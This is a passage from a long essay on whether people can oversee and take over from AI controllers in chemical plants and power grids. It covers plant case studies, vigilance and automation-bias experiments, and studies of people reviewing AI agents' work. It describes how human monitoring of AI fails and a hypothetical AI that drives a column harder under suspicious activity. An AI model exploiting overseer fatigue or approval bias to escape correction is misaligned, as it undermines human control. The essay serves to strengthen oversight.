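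A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. The substances in this one boil at similar temperatures, so the liquid has to stay close to a set level to keep the product from deteriorating. JSR also wants to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and a sudden shower can cool the air and upset the balance. The company had tried to automate the two most important valves with ordinary controllers, which correct a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, and with more advanced ones that use a mathematical model to choose the targets. Neither worked well enough, so operators set the valves by judgment, day and night.

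The AI learned the job by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn a higher score. It practised on a simulator engineers had built from the plant's design data. The two companies then compared its behaviour with past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. At that stage, operators typed the AI's values into the control system themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account that includes interviews with the plant's staff. Later in the same project, the AI began moving the valves directly, and the operators went from approving its actions to watching them.

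The plant kept its interlocks, which block actions unless certain conditions hold, as well as its emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. These safety layers can stop the unit but can't run it. JSR and Yokogawa planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned, but they have not published the plan.

During the 35 days, the operators had little to do but monitor. Several of them phoned one of the interviewed staff to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Stopping it was apparently simple, but they weren't sure they were allowed to. By the time of the interviews they felt comfortable leaving it alone, and the staff put its reliability at 100%. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems in nearly a year of operation, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. That record may justify their confidence, but it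 can also make operators complacent.

Staff at the plant say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. Normal operation meant setting these two valves by hand, and the staff say a person cannot work both at once as the AI does. The AI uses 40% less steam than manual control did, so going back would raise steam use by about 67% (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67) unless the operators have improved since. They may have, because the staff say they gain new know-how by watching the AI.

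ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023 and has since used it routinely. Its staff are developing a new model that they hope will hold the level within 2% of its target instead of 5%, and they would like to use the AI in the downstream polymerisation plant too. Yokogawa's accounts seem to conflict about what happened after a maintenance shutdown in 2022. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could remain in use after engineers had modified the plant, but its later account describes a new version that started that April. It is therefore unclear whether the AI tolerated the changes to the plant or its engineers adapted it to them.

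All of this information comes from the vendor and its customer. It doesn't include how often anyone has run the column by hand since 2022, and an override depends on that practice. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, gives the retirement of experienced staff as one reason for welcoming the AI, but they are the people who could most easily take over from it.

### Grid control rooms

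Most AI in the energy sector up to 2025 made forecasts, for example of electricity demand or prices, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. A forecast is advice as long as a person reads it and decides what to do, but if it feeds directly into software that buys or activates power, it affects the grid without anyone accepting it.

The most detailed example of AI in daily use comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. CAISO uses AI to deal with outages, mostly of equipment that owners want to take out of service for maintenance. It receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. Staff must check that each request is complete and that the grid can cope without the equipment.

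CAISO began testing the tool in 2025, one component at a time. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built it, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it was in production by mid-2026. Every night it processes more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, compares them with past outages and flags anomalies. Other components answer questions about operating procedures and monitor critical outages as conditions change. The tool only advises people, who make the decisions. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote during the pilot, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, that CAISO's operators would keep the final decision, and Khuhro reports that reviewers still have it.

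Running without this tool should be fairly easy. Planning for an outage can start 90 to 120 days ahead, so losing the tool for a night would rarely be an emergency. Staff would go back to reading the requests themselves, which used to take around 40 hours of analysts' time for each day's outages, or about three and a half minutes per request. CAISO would need to keep enough staff who can do this.

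It is harder to know whether the reviewers catch what the AI misses. Khuhro reports the time saved but no rate of missed problems, and time was also the first measure of success that Latitude Media reported for the pilot. When someone raised this issue at a conference in 2026, the panel answered in part that a person provides a second line of defence. But a reviewer who starts with the AI's list of anomalies will probably look hardest at the requests on it, which leaves room for automation bias. CAISO could measure how often reviewers miss problems by having people review a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's notes.

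Real-time decision-support tools are at an earlier stage. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. The grid operator TenneT uses it to help staff relieve overloaded lines. It presents evidence for and against several options instead of making one recommendation to accept or reject. Staff still have to weigh the options, which should preserve more skill than clicking "accept" would.

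Two other projects are still exploring how language models could help run and plan the grid. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory NLR, presents eGridGPT, a chatbot meant to help operators interpret large amounts of grid data quickly. The slides identify abnormal and emergency operation as when operators most need help, but operators also have the least time then to check a chatbot's answer. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step towards AI agents that run simulations for grid planners. These agents also produce advice, and the paper lists human oversight as a requirement.

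Researchers have tested direct AI control in simulated grids. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), an AI agent that managed congestion usually kept more than 90% of its normal performance under fairly simple disturbances. When the disturbances came from a program that had learned how to interfere, the agent fell below 30% on all three measures. Such well-targeted disturbances are unlikely to come from bad weather but might come from an intruder.

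### What Nordic operators expect

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports on a questionnaire that 15 Nordic grid operators completed. The operators regard automation as essential but worry about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they will need. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis that appears to draw on the same 15 responses, gives the details.

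All 15 expected more highly automated tools to become common, and 12 thought these would make their work more efficient. Nine were optimistic about them. Nine were dissatisfied with the tools they already had, and some complained of bugs and of new systems that arrived without a proper introduction. One engineer wrote that training sometimes amounts to learning by doing.

The operators want automation mainly for its speed. Wind and solar output changes quickly, and the Nordic electricity market is moving from hourly trading periods to 15-minute ones. Staff have mostly called up one important type of reserve power by telephone. A balancing engineer wrote that everything must be automated because people cannot repeat their current manual work every 15 minutes. Another operator, an analyst, agreed that manual operation is outdated, but wondered whether staff would stay practised in the fallback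 procedures or forget how to work without automation.

These two answers are difficult to reconcile. If the work is too fast for people when the automation is running, it will still be too fast when the automation fails. A Nordic control room would need a fallback other than today's manual methods, such as older software, longer trading periods or more power in reserve.

One engineer expected that the operator's role would be to take over when the automation fails, and wanted more training for rare events and a training room with the same layout as the real control room. The matching room would be a fairly cheap improvement, and it would help because even a skilled operator loses time in an emergency if they have to search for a display.

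Fifteen respondents are too few for the percentages to mean much. The grid companies' contacts passed the questionnaire on, so nobody knows how many operators ignored it. It also asked about automation in general rather than AI, and it recorded opinions without measuring how well operators perform without the tools.

### RAND's simulated grid

RAND, a US research organisation, has reported that a simulated grid performed worse as more of its operators used AI. The simulations are from *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025). The "operators" are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve. The model does not include control-room staff or human supervision of AI.

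All the players lose if supply and demand do not match. At each step, the model cuts some players off from the network at random and picks one player to revise its decision. If that player is still connected, it chooses action *a* with probability

*Pr(a) = exp[T × u(a)] / Σ exp[T × u(a′)]*

where *u(a)* is its payoff from the action, the sum covers every action it can consider, and *T* determines how strongly it favours the best one. Bad choices are therefore unlikely but possible.

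In the main experiment, players with AI could consider every action, while players without it could consider only actions close to their current one. The team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption, from one AI user of each type to twelve. With three of each type, total welfare rose quickly and then stayed fairly stable. With six or more, it rose faster still, but a growing number of runs fell to a much worse state and tended to stay there. A player who can consider every action occasionally makes a very large mistake that the next player may be unable to compensate for.

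Tapia and colleagues also tested three other advantages of AI, one at a time: deciding more often, losing contact with the network less often, and choosing the best action more reliably. None of them caused the decline. RAND's summary partly attributes the result to operators without AI struggling to understand the AI users' moves, but the model doesn't include that confusion. Players without AI had fewer options, which kept their mistakes small and steadied the grid.

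The working paper recommends human oversight, or keeping AI out of critical positions. It also suggests restricting the actions an AI can take. The simulations support this suggestion more directly, because they tested restricted AI users but never included an overseer. Runs with restricted AI users settled at a stable level, though below the best one. The simulations are weak evidence about real grids, because the team could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they based theirs, and they left out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which are how a real grid would usually collapse.

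### A proposal to prove the fallback

The joint guidance of December 2025 advises owners to keep the ability to return to manual operation but sets no standard for how well they must be able to do it. One AI safety writer has proposed a standard that would require staff to show they can run their plant for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed limits on errors. The writer details the proposal for chemical plants, whose shutdown systems would stay active throughout the test.

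Plant staff would decide in advance what triggers turning the AI off or reducing it to giving advice, and any one trigger would be enough. Some triggers concern the AI, such as corrupted sensor data or valves that swing back and forth after it changes a setting. Others concern the plant, such as a confirmed leak or a pressure close to the shutdown limit. An operator's suspicion would also count, for example if the AI's advice contradicted what they could see for themselves.

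The console operator could declare an AI emergency without asking anyone. Under this rule, the operators at Yokkaichi would not have needed to make their phone calls. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off and whether to shut the unit down. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

Each plant would also set a target time for reaching safe manual control, such as stabilizing the unit within 30 minutes, and check in drills or on a simulator that staff could meet it. Managers would track how many mistakes people made without the AI and what share of the staff had taken part. After a real fault, engineers would have to find the cause before the AI was put back into service. At first it would only give advice, while people continued to run the unit.

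The writer illustrates the idea with a hypothetical exercise and invented results. In the exercise, a high-pressure distillation column has used AI for three years when the AI starts pushing it harder. The column begins to oscillate, alarms contradict each other, and the security team sees suspicious activity in the AI's software. The operators switch the AI off.

The crew immediately lose the display that summarised the column's safety margins, and the alarm list fills up because nothing is filtering it. Newer staff do not know the normal manual settings. One junior operator realises they have only seen the column run without AI in training slides. The crew had expected to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but this looks likely to take considerably longer.

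The writer chose this outcome, so it isn't evidence that real crews would be slow, but it does suggest things to check. ENEOS Materials, for example, could search its shift records to see how many of its current operators have ever set the two valves by hand.

### Costs, risks and what a drill can predict

The proposal does not estimate costs, but rough figures from Yokkaichi and California suggest they would not be prohibitive in either place. One 72-hour drill a year would take up 0.8% of the year, so Yokkaichi would lose less than 1% of the AI's annual steam savings. The larger costs there would probably be spoiled product and extra staff on shift. At CAISO, analysts would spend about 120 hours reviewing outages by hand over the three days.

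The drill's benefits are less clear than its cost. Three days contain nine eight-hour shifts, so each crew at a plant with four crews would get only about two shifts of practice a year. A short period of manual control in every shift, as Bainbridge suggested, would provide far more practice and could cost less. The long drill is better at exposing problems that only appear after a day or two, such as having too few qualified people to cover the third night.

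The 72-hour figure also seems somewhat arbitrary. A butadiene column can usually be shut down, though this costs money, so it may not need to run without AI at all. A city's water supply might have to run without it for weeks after a cyberattack.

A more serious objection is that switching the AI off can itself cause harm. In separate modelling of a very cold week in Europe, RAND found that AI that reduced buildings' energy use more than doubled the grid's energy reserves. Turning it off for a drill in such a week would be reckless. The triggers can cause harm in the same way. If the AI controls a column better than people do, a rule that switches it off whenever the pressure nears a limit makes people take over when the column is hardest to control, possibly for no reason.

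Let *p* be the probability that the AI is really at fault when a trigger fires, *H* the expected loss from leaving a faulty AI in control, and *M* the expected extra loss from running the plant by hand. Switching off is worthwhile if

*p × H > M*

Suppose *H* is $1 million and *M* is $50,000. The operator should switch off the AI if the chance that it is at fault exceeds 5%. If the staff lose practice and *M* rises to $200,000, that threshold rises to 20%. Crews who have lost their skills are therefore right to hesitate longer, which leaves a faulty AI in control for longer. Drills lower *M*, so it becomes sensible to act on weaker suspicions.

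Reducing the AI to an adviser is less drastic than switching it off, and Yokkaichi has already worked that way. It does not help much if an intruder has tampered with the AI, since the advice would be wrong too. Entering the AI's valve settings also does not show that an operator could choose them. On a grid, a failed drill could cause a blackout, so the safest test is to have a second crew work out its own decisions without AI while the normal system keeps running. Managers could then compare the crew's decisions with the system's. This would test the crew's judgement, though its mistakes would have no consequences.

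Even a realistic drill leaves out part of the problem. Everyone knows that the AI is about to go off, so the drill does not test whether anyone would have noticed a fault. Managers will be tempted to pick a quiet week and their best crew. The sensor readings will be accurate, which they may not be in a real failure. A real failure may also need people outside the control room, as in Ukraine, where crews restored power by hand at substations after a cyberattack in 2015.

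Passing a few drills is weaker evidence that crews can take over than it seems, even if the drills are as hard as real takeovers. A plant whose crews would fail half of all takeovers still has a 1 in 16 chance of passing four drills in a row (0.5⁴). At one drill a year, it could go four years without a failure. Unannounced drills would help, as would simulator sessions in which one of the readings is false. A failed drill is more informative, because a crew that cannot steady the column on a quiet morning with engineers standing by is unlikely to do better at night with a faulty level sensor.

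## Experiments on people watching reliable automation

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people notice faults, a part of the job that planned drills leave out. They give people a machine that works most of the time, decide in advance when it will fail, and count how many failures people catch. Most of these experiments use simple simulations, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a control room, though the conditions under which people stop noticing failures probably will.

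### Watching for something rare

Sustained attention is the ability to keep looking for a signal over a long period in which it seldom appears. To measure it, an experimenter gives someone a display to watch, makes the signal appear at unpredictable moments, and records how many signals the person reports and how quickly. The experimenter also has to count false reports, because a person could catch every signal by pressing the button constantly. A standard index of sensitivity combines the two:

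*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

Here *H* is the share of signals the person catches, *F* is the share of harmless events they wrongly report, and *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The index *d′* separates two reasons for catching fewer signals. If someone becomes more reluctant to press the button, *H* and *F* both fall and *d′* can stay the same, but if they look less carefully, *d′* falls.

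Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of this problem after a request from Britain's Royal Air Force, and published his clock test in 1948. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly until the end.

The clock test involved no automation, so the decline came from the watching itself and not from too much trust in a machine. Researchers have since found the same vigilance decrement in people who monitor industrial processes, partly automated trains and computer networks. If an operator catches nine faults in ten when fresh, a 10% fall leaves about eight in ten. That loss matters, but relying on a machine can cause a larger one.

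### Four gauges and a green light

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how a person's monitoring changes when software normally does it for them. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report by the same researchers for the US Navy, describes the experimental design in detail.

Twenty-four adults worked at a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four gauges for temperature and pressure, and software did most of that. When a pointer strayed, the software usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault. Then a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.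 After ten seconds the pointer went back by itself, so people who missed a fault could easily fail to learn that they had. (Alarm software in an Ohio control room also failed without telling anyone before the blackout of 2003.)

Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of them and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the rest, reliability alternated between those two levels from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks in four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters shut the software off for the last two blocks.

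The two groups started out about equal. From the second block, the people with variable software caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. The people with constant software continued to catch few of them. When the software was turned off and they had to find all sixteen faults themselves, they improved but did not catch up within 20 minutes.

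Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no measurable difference. People whose software missed seven of the sixteen faults in every block monitored it no better than people whose software missed two, which suggests that complacency is not limited to excellent automation. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constancy would matter. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter reinforces the view. Software whose reliability keeps changing gives them less chance to form one. Another possible explanation is that the variable group had seen the software get noticeably worse and had reason to expect that it would happen again.

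The effect also depended on whether people had other tasks. When Parasuraman and colleagues had participants only watch the gauges, the participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. People who also have to steer with a joystick must attend to it continuously, because any lapse is visible immediately. They can ignore an automatically controlled gauge for several minutes with no visible consequence, so when they are short of attention, they watch the gauges less.

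Giving an overseer no other work may not be enough to keep them attentive. Mackworth's participants also had no other work, and their detection still declined. His watches lasted two hours and the sessions with the gauges only half an hour, which may explain part of the difference in results. An overseer with nothing else to do may become less attentive over a long watch, while one with other duties may stop checking within about 20 minutes. The four people on shift at Hwaseong are closer to the second case, because they have eight AI-run processes and a plant to look after.

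### Experts, training and takeovers

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts, novices and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The EU's rule that providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias therefore relies on a method that had mostly failed by 2010.

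In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct performance. They distinguished wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency. An operator can examine an AI's recommendation to close the wrong valve, but must already be looking to notice a leak the AI missed. The first failure is an especially bad time for either lapse, because everything the operator has seen so far supports trusting the machine.

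People who notice that automation has failed still have to decide what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and automated it with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing. People who are given a route can follow it without working out where things are or what follows from each turning, as they would have to if they were choosing it themselves.

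That finding suggests that requiring human approval is not enough to make control safe. A person who approves each action is more involved in the work than one who only watches, but can still process the information passively if the AI has already drawn the conclusion and the person normally accepts it.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, and ranked the systems by degree of automation. The degree is higher when a machine takes over later stages of a task, such as deciding and acting instead of gathering information, and when it does more of the work within a stage. CAISO's outage tool, which flags anomalies for reviewers, would rank below the controller that moves the valves at Yokkaichi. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation improved routine performance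 and reduced workload, but it lowered situation awareness and made people worse at recovering from failures.

An owner who judges a system by its ordinary days will see only the benefit of that trade, because the steam savings appear every month and a slow takeover happens once in several years, if at all.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex control rooms, doubt that such data can predict how people perform there. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should derive principles from observing real complex systems. Their caution is reasonable when applied to the size of the effect. A grid operator has colleagues, procedures and years of training, and may do better than the experiments suggest, but also has far more than four gauges to watch. The direction of the effect seems more reliable, because Bainbridge had reached much the same conclusion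 from process plants and cockpits.

### Four hundred false stops

Even an attentive overseer faces an arithmetic problem when harmful actions are very rare. Suppose an operator reviews 20,000 actions proposed by an AI, one of which is harmful. The operator catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of good ones. Both rates are invented, but they describe a fairly competent operator.

The expected number of false stops is 19,999 × 0.02, or about 400, compared with 0.6 correct stops, so only about one stop in 670 would be correct. At 480 decisions an hour, the upper estimate for approving everything at Hwaseong, the operator would finish in just over five eight-hour shifts and make about 77 false stops in each.

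Each false stop pauses the process and requires a colleague to check an action the AI had right. After a few hundred false stops without catching a real error, most people would start giving the AI the benefit of the doubt, and their manager would probably encourage it. They would also score higher on a crude performance measure, since the diligent operator makes the right decision on 98% of actions, while someone who approves all 20,000 without reading them is right on 99.995%.

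Becoming more reluctant to intervene reduces the false stops, but it also reduces the chance of catching the harmful action. The operator in the example has a *d′* of about 2.3. If that stays the same and only their readiness to press the button changes, the standard model gives these results:

| Operator's readiness to stop the AI | False stops in 20,000 actions | Chance of stopping the harmful one |
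|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 20 | 22% |
| As in the example | 400 | 60% |
| Eager | about 3,050 | 90% |

For the plant's owner, 400 false stops may be worthwhile. If each costs $500, the total is $200,000, and a 60% chance of preventing the harm is worth that whenever the harm would cost more than about $333,000. Sending badly treated water to a city could easily cost more. But the operator experiences one unnecessary interruption after another, and may work for months without making a stop that mattered.

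Workers already ignore alarms that are correct much more often than those in the example. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures from the security company Vectra AI showing that teams that defend computer networks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% to be false. That is about five false alerts for each real one, compared with 667 false stops for each correct stop in the example, yet analysts still learn to ignore whole classes of alert. In hospitals, where 85% to 99.4% of alarms are invalid, the "cry-wolf" effect measurably slows the response to real emergencies.

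The comparison is imperfect because an alert comes from a machine, while a stop comes from the operator's own judgement, and people may be more patient with their own mistakes than with a machine's. But the operator has a further reason to hold back, because each false stop is attributed to them.

### Is "complacency" a fair word?

The word "complacency" suggests carelessness, and one can object that it blames people for dividing their attention sensibly. Nobody can watch everything, so a person with three tasks ought to spend the least time on the one that usually runs without help. On this view, an experimenter who arranges a few failures and counts the misses has shown only that attention is limited. The instructions in the gauge experiment support the objection. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, although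 they added that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch what it missed.

The same experiment provides good evidence against this objection. Both groups received those instructions and had the same average failure rate, 4.5 missed faults per block. If people had matched their checking to the failure rate, the groups should have performed alike. But the people with variable software caught far more faults, and they did no worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. The constant group could apparently have monitored much better without doing worse on its other tasks. It also didn't check more when the software missed seven faults instead of two, as it should have if people were dividing their attention sensibly.

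People do check less than they should, at least in that simulation, but they don't necessarily deserve the blame. The effect appeared in experts as well as novices and disappeared when people had a single task, which points to the design of the job. Conklin and colleagues make a similar point about a sailor watching a submarine's cybersecurity display, which covers nearly a thousand devices. Some of its alerts will never clear, because they come from the way the system was installed. The sailor reasonably concludes that the display is noise, which is catastrophic when an intruder gets in. Retraining the sailor would not remove the alerts that led to that conclusion.

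### People overseeing AI agents

Researchers can now also study people who oversee AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. These overseers usually judge finished work instead of watching gauges, so they have more to examine and often more time to do it.

The clearest measurements come from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The instructions warned everyone that code could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

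Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the study had a result. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. They were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a manager would have learned very little by asking an overseer "are you sure?"

In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code beyond the compulsory test, but not always in ways that could reveal the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 cases, people made only general checks like the first two. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed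 the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not understand what it meant.

A power company would have the same difficulty if it logged whether its operators opened the right screens. It could tell from the log that they had checked something, but not whether the check could have revealed the fault.

Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This tentatively suggests that someone overseeing an AI that controls chemical dosing at a water plant needs knowledge of water treatment more than knowledge of AI.

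Performance also improved, from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three tasks. They recognised defects more often in the second half, although they did not check more often. Practice or the mix of tasks may account for some of the gain, because the defects varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved one defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time.

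People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This looks a good deal like complacency, since one success was apparently enough to restore their trust. But the second group had only six people, and the study found no overall difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

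*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. It mainly argues that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. According to the paper, people who approve an agent's steps all day suffer from "approval fatigue" and stop reading them. They also do less of the underlying work, so their skills fade, as Bainbridge described. The paper supports these claims with earlier research on automation, studies of chatbot users, and developers' accounts of supervising coding agents.

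Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider, though they have not measured it. Developers often train AI on people's reactions to it. If a tired overseer approves whatever plans are fluent and easy to skim, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour such plans, which are harder to scrutinise. The loop should matter less for a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which was trained on a simulator, than for a chatbot trained on whether grid operators accept its advice.

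The measurements support the argument that having a person present does not amount to oversight, and that people can be active without evaluating anything. The evidence that oversight degrades the overseer is weaker. Dissanayake's overseers, who received their results, improved over one laboratory session. This suggests that oversight need not degrade overseers if somebody tells them what they missed. It doesn't refute Mitchell and her co-authors, who are mostly concerned with loss over a much longer time and would point out that workers rarely receive their results.

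The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that people judge the pages a search engine returns but authorise the actions an agent takes, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults. The point about the pace of change applies less to a waterworks that keeps the same dosing model for three years.

In a smaller study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists in four workshops had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. Because the workshops recorded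 what people experienced and wanted, they are better evidence about morale than about accuracy. Morale matters because an overseer who finds the job pointless is unlikely to keep doing it well for years.

### Which remedies work

**Shorter watches** are the oldest remedy. Mackworth found that shorter working periods, breaks and feedback all improved detection. At Hwaseong, four people could take half-hour turns at the screen, but each would start without knowing what the plant was doing. Bainbridge's operators took 15 to 30 minutes to find that out, which would be half or all of each turn.

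Breaks also do little for complacency, because a rested person who trusts the machine still doesn't look at it. Participants in the gauge experiment worked in four sessions of only 30 minutes each, and those whose software had constant reliability monitored poorly in every session.

Inserted test faults address trust more directly. Software occasionally shows the operator a false fault, and managers record whether the operator responds. Mitchell and colleagues call these faults canaries and suggest that an operator who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

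In the invented example, suppose the company adds 100 test faults to the 20,000 actions. At the same 60% catch rate, the operator makes about 60 correct stops alongside the 400 false ones. Roughly one stop in eight is then right, instead of one in 670, so intervening no longer feels futile. The company can also measure the operator's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Without test faults, it would have to wait for two million actions to see 100 harmful ones.

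In the gauge experiment, people whose software failed seven times in every block were no more watchful than those whose software failed twice, so adding more tests may not help if their rate is fixed. The rate should probably vary, with several tests on one shift and none on another. Conklin and colleagues propose something similar for their submarine, where the system would occasionally force a person to review a decision the AI had handled alone, partly to keep its reliability from seeming constant. They have not tested the idea. If Dissanayake's 1-in-11 result holds up, the tests would also have to be fairly frequent, because their effect may disappear after a single success.

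Test faults can be dangerous in a live plant because an operator who believes a false reading may open a real valve. The software must therefore intercept the operator's response before it reaches the equipment. Operators may also learn to recognise the tests, or mistake a real fault for a test. A company can also use the scores to discipline operators, which would give them a good reason to stop everything.

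Handing tasks back to people at intervals is close to Bainbridge's suggestion of a little manual control in every shift. In an experiment on this in the 1992 report, eighteen people did all three cockpit tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then did all three by hand for another ten. They went through this cycle four times. Six others did an unrelated task in the middle period. Returning to manual control did no lasting harm to performance, and automating one task improved performance on some of the others, although this benefit shrank with practice.

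Those results suggest that handing work back does little harm. They are weaker evidence of a benefit, because the experiment did not test whether people who regularly took over a task were quicker to notice when the automation failed at it. Even in these short automated periods, participants noted only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities built into the experiment, and they did worst on fuel management, the most complicated of the three tasks. Ten minutes is also far too short for anyone to lose a skill. In a real plant, each handover is a small disturbance, so the operator should take over when conditions are calm.

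**Judging first** means that the operator records a decision before seeing the AI's. This counters automation bias because people cannot follow advice they have not yet received. It also keeps them actively processing information, which Endsley and Kiris thought people did less of under automation. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong answers when they were made to think before or while receiving AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users like such systems less.

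Time is the main obstacle. At 480 decisions an hour, an operator has seven and a half seconds for each, which is too little to choose a chemical dose independently. A company could require operators to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's on a random 1% of actions. In the example, that would be 200 judgements in total, or about 40 minutes of every shift at a minute each. The sample would have only a 1% chance of including the harmful action, so it would be very unlikely to stop that action directly. But operators would stay in practice, and managers could see how often operators and the AI disagree. CAISO's outage requests arrive days or months ahead, so staff there could make far more of their judgements unaided.

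For work done by agents, overseers could judge first in another way, by writing down what might be wrong with the result and how to check it before they look. Dissanayake's participants failed mostly because they had no such test, and someone who had written "try a refund" beforehand would have found the billing error. Nobody in that study tried this, so its benefit remains a guess.

A company could also **send the operator less to review**. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating how busy a submarine's crew is from data the vessel already records, such as the number of nearby ships and whether a torpedo tube is open, and holding back low-value alerts when the crew is busy. The system would log every hidden alert for later audit. They think the approach could extend to industrial control. It would reduce false alarms, but they acknowledge that when an AI handles more by itself, people can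 also learn to approve whatever is left. They hypothesize that their measurements of the vessel predict how well people review alerts, but they have not yet tested this.

Managers might prefer to detect lapses as they happen. In Dissanayake's study, the time people spent on a task distinguished those who found a defect from those who missed it, but eye movements and heart rate did not do so reliably. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also typed for a smaller share of the time on the tasks they resolved, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company could therefore look for reviews that keep getting shorter while approvals stay constant. But employees who know they are being timed can leave the screen open longer and approve the action without reviewing it.

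## Three power-grid emergencies: unseen faults, manual restoration and collapse in seconds

A missed fault on a power grid, unlike one in a laboratory experiment, can leave millions of people without electricity. Investigators then reconstruct what the operators knew and did, sometimes to the second. Their accounts of emergencies in Ohio in 2003, Ukraine in 2015, and Spain and Portugal in 2025 show how much time people had and how much they needed. AI didn't cause any of these emergencies, but anyone overriding an AI on a grid would face the same limits.

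Grid operators must keep supply equal to demand, hold the voltage within a set range, and avoid putting more power through a line than it can carry. When a line disconnects, or "trips", the power it was carrying moves immediately to other lines. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that losing any single line or generator would not overload the rest.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003: the alarms stop

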